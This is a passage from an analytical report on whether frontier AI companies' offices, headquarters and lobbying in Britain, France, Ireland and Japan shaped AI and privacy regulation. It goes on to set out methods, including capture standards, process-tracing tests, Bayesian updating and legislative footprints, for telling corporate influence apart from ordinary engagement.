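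The two companies' large new London offices did not prevent the interruption. They may have helped to end it by giving Narayan more people to talk to, but the decision was up to Washington. The episode also weakens the argument that Britain should protect its access by not passing a law, because Britain had no such law and lost access anyway. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had recommended in July that a regulator be able to compel companies to hand over models for testing (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). That power would help if a company were reluctant, but much less if the American government had ordered it not to comply.

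### Pressure for rules grew along with the offices

Having a presence in the UK did not shield AI companies from parliamentary scrutiny in 2026. Byrne's committee called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing. In letters that September, he asked whether safety testing should be mandatory, what would make a company stop developing a powerful model, and whether regulators should be able to block a release (Koopman, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*).

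All four companies sent representatives on 13 October. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), they had to answer evidence that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees had given earlier that day. Local staff probably made this easier. Three of the four letters went to executives responsible for Britain or the wider region. But a local office doesn't guarantee that the person in charge will attend. In 2018, even though Facebook had a large engineering office in London, Mark Zuckerberg refused to appear before a Commons committee and sent his chief technology officer.

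The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of powers to obtain models, require incident reports and halt a release. It recommends legislation and an international convention.

Britain tightened some content rules while the labs were expanding. Parliament gave ministers powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring chatbots under existing duties on illegal content (Westminster Brief), and the government banned the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. Both changes apply to products the labs sell. They followed a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. This suggests that a visible harm can outweigh a government's wish to look welcoming to AI companies.

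The government moved much less on frontier models. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it would not back a bill to ban superintelligence, though it was exploring narrower measures. Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that by late September the government had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for tougher safety rules. Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to legislate "wherever necessary" but said the government would not look to law alone.

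In his evidence on 30 November, Burnham said that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had reached the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript published by Byrne. That rise might have made the government more worried about AI, and so changed its tone, whether or not the labs were in London.

### In France, the company was French

France is a stronger case of a government defending an AI company, but the company was French. Mistral was founded in Paris in 2023. Cédric O, who had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022, became a shareholder and adviser, according to Birhane and colleagues. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European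 companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

In October 2023, French, German and Italian officials met people from the technology industry. The next month, their governments proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of the binding duties that the European Parliament wanted. A campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory says that Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, played a key role in France's opposition. The evidence for this is mainly O's closeness to President Macron and the order of events. Macron had wanted a national AI industry for years, so he might have taken the same position without O's advice. Italy also took this position, although it had no developer comparable to Mistral or Germany's Aleph Alpha.

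Hosting foreign labs evidently did little to soften France's treatment of the companies that own them. Meta opened an AI lab in Paris in 2015, and Google opened one in 2018. In January 2019 the French privacy regulator fined Google €50 million, and later that year France introduced a tax on large digital companies, most of them American. But the labs did have an indirect effect, because Mistral's three founders had worked for Meta and Google DeepMind in Paris. A foreign lab can train people who later start a national company, and the government may then defend that company's interests.

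France did not get its main demand, because the binding duties stayed in the Act. The Act spares many openly released models from some paperwork, which suited Mistral, but the Parliament had also wanted some exceptions for open-source software. Less than three months after the deal on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was awkward for anyone who had defended the company as Europe's alternative to American technology.

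### Ireland's lenient drafts

Ireland offers firmer evidence than Britain or France, because EU procedure leaves a record of what the host country's regulator wanted and how the other regulators responded. The Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator in cross-border privacy cases involving Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and OpenAI, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It writes a draft decision, the other national regulators can object, and a European board settles any remaining dispute.

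| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30m–€50m | €225m |
| Facebook, advertising (January 2023) | €28m–€36m | €210m |
| Instagram, advertising (January 2023) | €18m–€23m | €180m |
| Facebook, data transfers to the US (May 2023) | None | €1,200m |

The Irish regulator would have imposed at most €109 million in fines across these four cases. After the other regulators objected, the total was €1.8 billion, almost 17 times as much. The law was worded the same in every country, so the difference came entirely from enforcement.

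Enforcement was also slow. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems first complained about Facebook's data transfers in 2013, ten years before the fine. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved.

The Irish regulator has a reasonable defence. It has had far more large cases than its counterparts, it settles many complaints without a formal decision, and its fines have to survive appeals in court. It has also imposed more in fines than any other regulator in the EU, though companies have appealed against most of the largest. The four cases in the table exaggerate the usual gap, because regulators disagreed in all of them. No other regulator objected to later Irish drafts that led to fines of €310 million for LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million for TikTok in 2025.

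The companies were still in Dublin when Ireland's regulator became stricter, which suggests that hosting headquarters doesn't always make a regulator lenient. Luxembourg, which hosts Amazon's European headquarters, fined the company €746 million in 2021. Inexperience and legal caution probably explain part of the Irish regulator's early leniency, and it seems to have learned from other regulators' objections what they would accept.

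Hosting company headquarters also gave the Irish regulator power that it has used over AI. In August 2024 the regulator took X, Elon Musk's social network, to the High Court in Dublin for training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. So a local headquarters can lead to either slow or very fast enforcement.

### Japan's light rules came first

In Japan, the order of events suggests that light rules may help attract labs, or at least that labs didn't create those rules. Japan changed its copyright law in 2018 to let companies in most circumstances analyse copyrighted works, including for AI training. OpenAI opened its Tokyo office in April 2024, more than five years after the change took effect, and Anthropic followed in 2025.

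Japan's general AI law came later, in May 2025, soon after AI labs had arrived, and contains no fines. Japan had relied on voluntary AI guidelines since at least 2019, and its own large companies also wanted to keep them. In February 2024, a team from the governing party proposed a departure from this approach, with binding duties for developers of frontier models, but the proposal failed. OpenAI's new office may have contributed to its failure, though there is no good evidence that it did.

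In October 2025, Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training similar to Japan's, but Anthropic still opened an office in Sydney. Japan's law is therefore limited evidence of a link between where labs open offices and what rules a country adopts.

### Threats to leave

A threat to leave a country, withhold a product or cancel an investment, known as an exit threat, should frighten a government only if the company would be better off carrying it out. Let $v$ be the company's yearly profit in the country, $c$ the cost of obeying the rule there, $k$ the cost if other countries copied the rule, and $p$ how much more likely they are to copy it if the company gives in. Leaving pays if

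$$c + p\,k > v$$

Suppose a British testing law would cost a developer £20 million a year, and the developer earns £300 million a year from British customers. The law alone is no reason to leave. If copies of the law elsewhere would cost the developer £1 billion a year, leaving makes sense only if accepting the law would raise the chance of copying by more than 28 percentage points. A threat to leave the EU is usually even less believable, because the developer earns more from customers there. Holding back one product for a few months costs a company much less, so governments have more reason to take that threat seriously.

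| Case | Threat or action | What the company did next | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the EU, 2023 | Might stop operating if it could not comply with the AI Act | Said two days later that it had no plans to leave; opened a Dublin office | The Parliament voted for separate duties on these models within weeks, and the final Act has such duties |
| Meta and the EU, 2024–25 | Withheld Llama models that handle images | Excluded EU companies from the licence for Llama 4 as well | Regulators allowed some AI training on personal data; the Commission proposed easing the law |
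| OpenAI and Britain, 2026 | Paused the Stargate UK data centre, citing energy costs and regulation | Announced a larger London office the next week | Copyright law had not changed by October |

Sam Altman said in London on 24 May 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. The Parliament was then preparing its position on the Act. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, publicly accused the company of attempted blackmail. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so it was threatening to withdraw ChatGPT, not jobs. The duties survived, and the threat may even have made it harder for politicians to be seen giving way.

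Meta carried out its threat. In July 2024 it said it would keep its next image-capable models out of the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment, and the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025 still excluded companies based there. Meta objected mostly to privacy law. In June 2024 the Irish privacy regulator had got it to pause plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts. The regulator let the training go ahead with added safeguards in May 2025, and that November the Commission proposed changing the law to make such training easier.

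The rule moved in Meta's direction, but probably not because Meta's models were unavailable in Europe. European regulators had agreed on a common view of AI training in December 2024, and many other companies had asked for the same change. Meta kept its Paris lab open throughout, although companies in France could not use its newest model.

In Britain, the threat came from a minister. No developer is known to have told Reynolds that it would withhold its models if Parliament passed a law, and he may have been thinking of the American government, which had just shown that it could interrupt access. His warning would help a company that disliked the law as much as the company's own threat would, without harming its reputation. The EU's experience suggests that he exaggerated the danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their models there under binding duties, although some products have arrived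 late.

### Where presence makes a difference

A lab's presence most clearly affects enforcement, but that presence has to be a legal headquarters. The Irish drafts show that regulators wanted very different things under the same law, and the location of the headquarters determined which regulator wrote the first draft. Other countries could then object, which removed much of the advantage. Britain has no equivalent check, so a lenient British regulator could stay lenient for longer.

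Research offices seem mostly to make it easier for researchers and executives to meet ministers, testers and MPs. They also give companies and officials more reasons to sign agreements. If the pattern Tallberg and colleagues found in Europe holds for frontier labs, they add to the number of local businesses that want light rules. They have not given the AI Security Institute reliable access to unreleased models.

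The evidence on timing is weaker. Hopes of American investment probably contributed to the first postponement of Britain's bill, but fear of the Trump administration could have produced the same delay. There is even less evidence that research offices changed the content of a rule. France fought hardest over content, but it did so for a French company, which could hardly have threatened to leave for a home country elsewhere.

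## Tests for telling influence from ordinary engagement

Many AI rules have moved towards what some company wanted, but in most of these cases something other than the company could explain the move. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, find the same problem in several generations of research on regulation. A rule that matches an industry's wishes doesn't prove capture, because officials may be representing voters who want the same thing, they may have good reasons to treat some firms differently, or the rule may suit both the industry and the public.

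### What it takes to prove capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the book that contains this chapter, sets out a standard of proof. Its editors, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, ask three things of anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator:

1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show that it is wrong;
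2. evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry deliberately worked for this move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that a company had a motive or benefited does not meet the third condition. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, warned that every regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for groups that both gained and employed lobbyists is almost certain to find some.

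Even a frank letter from the industry may prove little. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the federal railway commission, predicting that it would come round to "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only what one interested lawyer expected, though scholars have cited it ever since as evidence of capture. Google's boast about slowing the EU's privacy law is somewhat better evidence, because it describes something that had already happened.

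In arguments about AI, people skip the first condition more often than the others. Anyone who calls the delay to the EU's high-risk duties an example of capture has to explain why the public would have been better off if the duties had begun on time but without technical standards. There may well be a good explanation, but the companies' satisfaction with the delay isn't one. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using a statute's aims as one measure of the public interest. This works fairly well for enforcement, such as the Irish regulator's lenient draft fines, but badly when the complaint is that companies shaped the statute itself. The United States also has no general AI statute to use.

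Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation or with a completely new one. They add "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets weaker rules or weaker enforcement rather than protection from competitors. Most worries about AI companies are about corrosive capture. In one of their examples, federal banking agencies overrode state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s, which resembles today's dispute over state AI laws. But federal pre-emption of state AI laws would still have to meet the same three conditions to count as capture.

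Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, objects that hardly any case could satisfy this standard without controversy. The editors' best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market until its abolition, but they say proof of the industry's role even there "remains elusive". Wallach also criticizes one contributor to the book for inferring capture from an industry's heavy and consistent influence on transport rules without saying what the public interest was. Wallach says her data could equally show "business winning arguments legitimately".

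This criticism is fair, but it is a better argument for limiting use of the word "capture" than for accepting weaker proof. A researcher can show that a company changed a clause without first deciding what the public interest is.

### Two questions about each contact

Most dealings between a company and a government can be classified by asking whether the contact changed the rule and whether the means were open and fair. Transparency International EU's *Lobby transparency in the EU* (2026) gives examples of unfair means that codes of conduct should ban, including misleading information, payment for access and campaigns that hide whose interests they represent.

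Suppose a draft law requires AI developers to report every "malfunction" to a regulator within 24 hours. The table gives one invented example for each combination of answers.

| | Open and fair means | Unfair means |
|---|---|---|
| The contact changed the rule | A developer's published reply shows that the definition covers every wrong answer a chatbot gives. The regulator's engineers agree, and the ministry limits the duty to malfunctions that could cause serious harm. | A developer tells the minister privately that it needs 30 days to detect a malfunction, though its own records show that it takes hours. The ministry extends the deadline to 30 days. |
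| The contact did not change the rule | A developer asks for 30 days at a public hearing. The ministry refuses and publishes its reasons. | A developer secretly pays for a campaign that claims to speak for small start-ups and demands the removal of the clause. The ministry keeps it. |

In the first example, the developer made the rule lighter and probably better, because a regulator that receives thousands of reports a day about wrong answers could easily miss the one about a dangerous failure. A researcher who treats every lighter rule as a loss for the public would count this useful technical advice as harm.

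Whether lobbying is fair depends on officials as well as companies. In its *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024), the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, calls lobbying a legitimate way to take part in public decisions and asks officials to seek out the views of people who may be underrepresented.

### How process tracing works

Whether a contact changed a rule is usually harder to establish than whether the means were fair, because nobody can observe $r_0$, the rule the government would have adopted without the contact. Researchers who use process tracing look for the explanation that best fits the evidence left by a single decision. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much a researcher learns from finding the evidence and from failing to find it.

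| Test | If the evidence is there | If it is missing | Example for a company's influence on a clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly supports the explanation | Slightly weakens it | The company met the responsible official a month before the change |
| Hoop | Keeps the explanation alive | Rules it out | The company's request reached the government before officials made their decision |
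| Smoking gun | Confirms the explanation | Weakens it somewhat | An internal email tells the drafter to use the company's clause because its data changed the minister's mind |
| Doubly decisive | Confirms the explanation and rules out others | Rules it out | A complete file gives the reason for every change, and names only the company's evidence for this one |

The hoop test in the table applies only to requests, so it can't rule out structural power. The doubly decisive test works only if the file is complete and honest, which is rare. Collier warns against treating the categories too rigidly, and in a later addendum he recommends thinking of the tests as points on a continuous scale.

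Several explanations can also be true at once. A minister who already had doubts about a clause may drop it when a company supplies a good argument. Proof of those doubts would not rule out the company's influence. A researcher would have to ask whether the doubts alone would have led the minister to drop the clause.

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes how researchers use process tracing to study lobbying. They establish what a group wanted, how it tried to get it, whom it could reach, how officials responded, what was finally decided and whether the group was satisfied. One well-known study credited a club of European industrialists with helping to pass the treaty that created the EU's single market. The evidence was the club's access to leaders, the similarity between its ideas and the decisions, and the timing. Most of this evidence makes influence more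 plausible without proving it, although several such pieces together are stronger than one.

Dür also points out that if a company lobbied privately and left no record, a strict researcher may conclude that it had no influence. Interviews can fill some gaps, but lobbyists may exaggerate their success to impress their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In European trade policy, charities complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the charities.

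### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Let $I$ mean that lobbying changed a clause, and $E$ be the evidence:

$$P(I \mid E) = \frac{P(I)\,P(E \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(E \mid I) + P(\text{not } I)\,P(E \mid \text{not } I)}$$

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real laws. Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that lobbying changed the clause. The final clause broadly matches what the company asked for, which the researcher thinks is 80% likely if lobbying changed the clause and 50% likely if it didn't.

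In a hypothetical set of 1,000 clauses like this one, lobbying changed 300. The company's request matches 240 of those 300 and 350 of the other 700. Lobbying therefore changed 240 of the 590 matching clauses, or about 41%. Since lobbying changed 30% of all the clauses, a match should make the researcher only slightly more suspicious.

Suppose the clause contains distinctive wording from the company's paper. The researcher thinks such wording would appear in 40% of the clauses that lobbying changed, since officials often rewrite what they accept, but in only 2% of the others. That would be 120 of the 300 clauses that lobbying changed and 14 of the other 700. The probability that lobbying changed this clause rises to 120 out of 134, or about 90%.

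| Evidence | Likely with influence | Likely without influence | If found, 30% becomes | If missing, 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agreement with the demand | 80% | 50% | 41% | 15% |
| Distinctive copied wording | 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |

Checking whether a clause broadly agrees with a company's demand is more informative when it doesn't, while checking for copied wording is more informative when some is found. The two results shouldn't be counted as independent evidence, because a clause that copies the company's wording will nearly always agree with its demand too.

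The 90% figure depends heavily on the 2%. Officials who have already decided to change a clause may borrow a company's wording to save time, so the company influences the words but not what the rule requires. If that happened in 10% of the clauses that lobbying didn't change, copied wording would raise the probability to only 63%. If the phrase is common in law, like the "disproportionate effort" that Google and the European Commission both used, it might appear 30% of the time without influence. The probability would then be 36%, barely higher than before the researcher checked the wording.

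### Questions to ask about a decision

A journalist or official who has no use for the formula can still ask what would look different if the company had had no influence. These questions cover most of the evidence that matters:

1. What did officials want before the company contacted them? A dated draft or memo is the closest available substitute for $r_0$.
2. In what order did things happen?
3. Does the rule use distinctive wording from the request? If so, did the company write it first, or was it repeating a draft that it had seen?
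4. Who else asked for the same change?
5. Did rival companies disagree? A technical claim is more believable if a competitor with the opposite interest confirms it.
6. Who asked for a meeting and didn't get one?
7. What reasons did the government publish, and do they explain why it acted when it did?

The sixth question is about fairness and the others are mainly about influence, although the fifth helps to show whether a company misled anyone.

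Asking questions four and five can overturn an accepted account of influence. In 1927 the American radio regulator decided not to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Wallach describes how Moss and a colleague went back to the records and found that engineers had opposed the expansion because they feared interference, manufacturers because it could make existing radios obsolete, and amateurs because they wanted the frequencies themselves. The broadcasters were divided, and some were the expansion's strongest supporters. Earlier writers had relied heavily on a single magazine and treated the decision as a classic case of broadcasters keeping out competitors.

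### Three AI decisions

The EU's sixteen-month delay to its high-risk duties passes the hoop test, because companies had asked for a delay before the Commission proposed one. The published reason, late technical standards, doesn't explain the timing well, but so many companies and governments wanted the delay that it can't be attributed to any one of them on this evidence. Internal Commission notes from July to November 2025, when the Commission changed its position, would be more useful than another comparison of the texts.

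The evidence is stronger for the August 2024 amendments to California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener publicly credited Anthropic, which comes close to proving the company's influence, but he had a reason to advertise that he had listened to a developer known for its concern about safety. Nothing in the known record suggests unfair means, so the amendments are probably a case of open contact that changed a rule. That does not establish whether they left Californians better protected.

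Britain's first postponement of its AI bill, in early 2025, is the weakest case for lobbying influence, because press reports did not identify a developer that had asked for it. A developer may have asked privately, or ministers may have acted without a request. Dür gives a similar example from farming, where the Commission probably anticipates farm lobbies' reactions when it writes its proposals. If ministers acted without a request, there is no contact to classify, and the best evidence would be the advice they read before they decided.

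### Records that would make the tests possible

Governments could make these questions much easier to answer by keeping better records. The most basic record is a dated copy of each draft, including the versions ministries circulate before publishing a proposal. Officials should also record what the company asked for in each meeting, since a note such as "discussed AI regulation" is no use for any of the tests.

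Chile, Peru, Lithuania and Slovenia already require officials to disclose their meetings in a registry, according to the OECD. The OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) counts 12 countries that publish ministers' diaries online, including who they met and what they discussed. Diaries leave out letters, social media campaigns and money given to other organisations. Lobbying registers could fill some of these gaps, but of the 29 countries that have one, only 12 require lobbyists to name the law or regulation they are trying to change.

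A legislative footprint brings this information together for one law. It lists who tried to influence the text or gave advice on it, and what they submitted. For the invented reporting rule, an entry might read:

> The draft of 3 March set a 24-hour deadline for reports. Developer A asked for 30 days on 10 March (letter attached). Charity B and the regulator's engineers objected on 14 March. The draft of 20 March set the deadline at 72 hours because tests showed that most malfunctions take two days to confirm.

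A reader could see from this that the developer got some of what it wanted, and that officials heard the other side and gave a reason someone could check. The footprint should also include requests that the government rejected, because omitting them would make companies look more successful than they were.

The OECD recommends that governments make footprints mandatory "to the extent possible" and publish them online in a form that people can check against other databases. Its definition of a footprint covers the contributors, their submissions and the steps officials took to include a range of people, but it does not require a reason for each change. Researchers would also need those reasons to tell which contributors succeeded in influencing the text.

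Since June 2024, Germany has similarly required federal ministries to disclose any significant outside influence on the laws they draft (JD Supra, *Spotlight on political laws*, 2024). Influence counts as significant if it leads a ministry to add a provision, drop one it had planned or make more than a minor change. In effect, the ministry has to estimate $r - r_0$ for its own draft. This is sensible because its officials know better than anyone what they had planned.

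The weakness is that each ministry decides for itself what was significant. A Bundestag paper cites a transparency alliance's finding that only 30 of the 120 bills that should have included a footprint by June 2025 mentioned one. The other 90 might have had no significant outside influence, or the ministries might have ignored the rule. A researcher can't tell which, so a missing entry is not evidence that nobody influenced the bill.

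Lange, Siever and Loeckel (2026), in *Zusammenstellung “Exekutiver Fußabdruck”*, went looking for good examples on behalf of three campaign groups and found three, none of which met all their requirements. One of the groups wants to put the footprint into statute and abolish the threshold, according to LobbyControl's *Reform und gesetzliche Verankerung der Regelung zum exekutiven Fußabdruck* (2026). (That document is an entry in Germany's lobbying register, where the group has to disclose its own lobbying for more disclosure.)

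The same German reform requires a side-by-side comparison of the existing law and the planned changes, according to the Bundesregierung's *Änderung der Gemeinsamen Geschäftsordnung der Bundesministerien* (2024). The comparison helps people understand a bill, but it doesn't show how the ministry's draft changed before publication, when much of the lobbying happens.

Experience in other countries suggests that enforcement matters at least as much as the wording of the requirement. Latvia expects the explanatory note attached to a bill to list all consultations and name the lobbyists involved, according to AALEP's *Legislative Footprint in EU Member States*. Institutions do not follow the rule, and nobody is responsible for enforcing it. Poland requires ministries to publish their drafting documents, which leaves officials less room to judge who mattered.

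### Candour, confidentiality and cost

Officials and companies may speak less frankly if they expect their conversations to become public. This is a serious objection for AI, because governments depend on developers to volunteer bad news, such as a model that behaved dangerously in a test. A footprint could leave out such reports and cover only requests to change a rule. Governments could also wait to publish the footprint until they adopt the rule, so officials can consider half-formed ideas without having to defend each one in public. Some conversations would still move to private phone calls, and some of those would go unrecorded.

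Secrecy also hurts honest companies, because people may suspect them even when their advice was good. In a 2023 survey that the OECD cites, 43% of people in its member countries thought their government would probably accept a corporation's demand for a policy that helped its industry but harmed society. A footprint could sometimes show this suspicion was wrong.

Some information has to stay confidential. A developer may need to tell a ministry about an unfixed security flaw or an unannounced model. The OECD allows exemptions for confidential information in the public interest and for market-sensitive information. The footprint can still record which clause a developer's confidential test results concerned and when the developer submitted them. Companies would have a reason to mark everything confidential, so an independent body should be able to read the originals and reject the label.

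The workload should be manageable if officials write the entries as they go. If a major AI bill attracts 400 submissions and meetings, and each takes 15 minutes to record, the total is 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one person's time. Reconstructing the same history after the law has passed would take much longer. The OECD suggests making lobbying registers easier to use by linking them to existing databases, filling in some fields automatically and offering menus of standard options. Footprints could use the same methods, and if ministries did most of the work, small charities would not need compliance staff to take part.

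A threshold would reduce the work further, but under Germany's, officials must judge how much a lobbyist mattered, which is what outsiders want to check. A safer threshold would require an entry whenever a draft changes whom a rule covers, what it requires, how officials enforce it or when it starts. Anyone with both drafts could then see whether an entry was missing.
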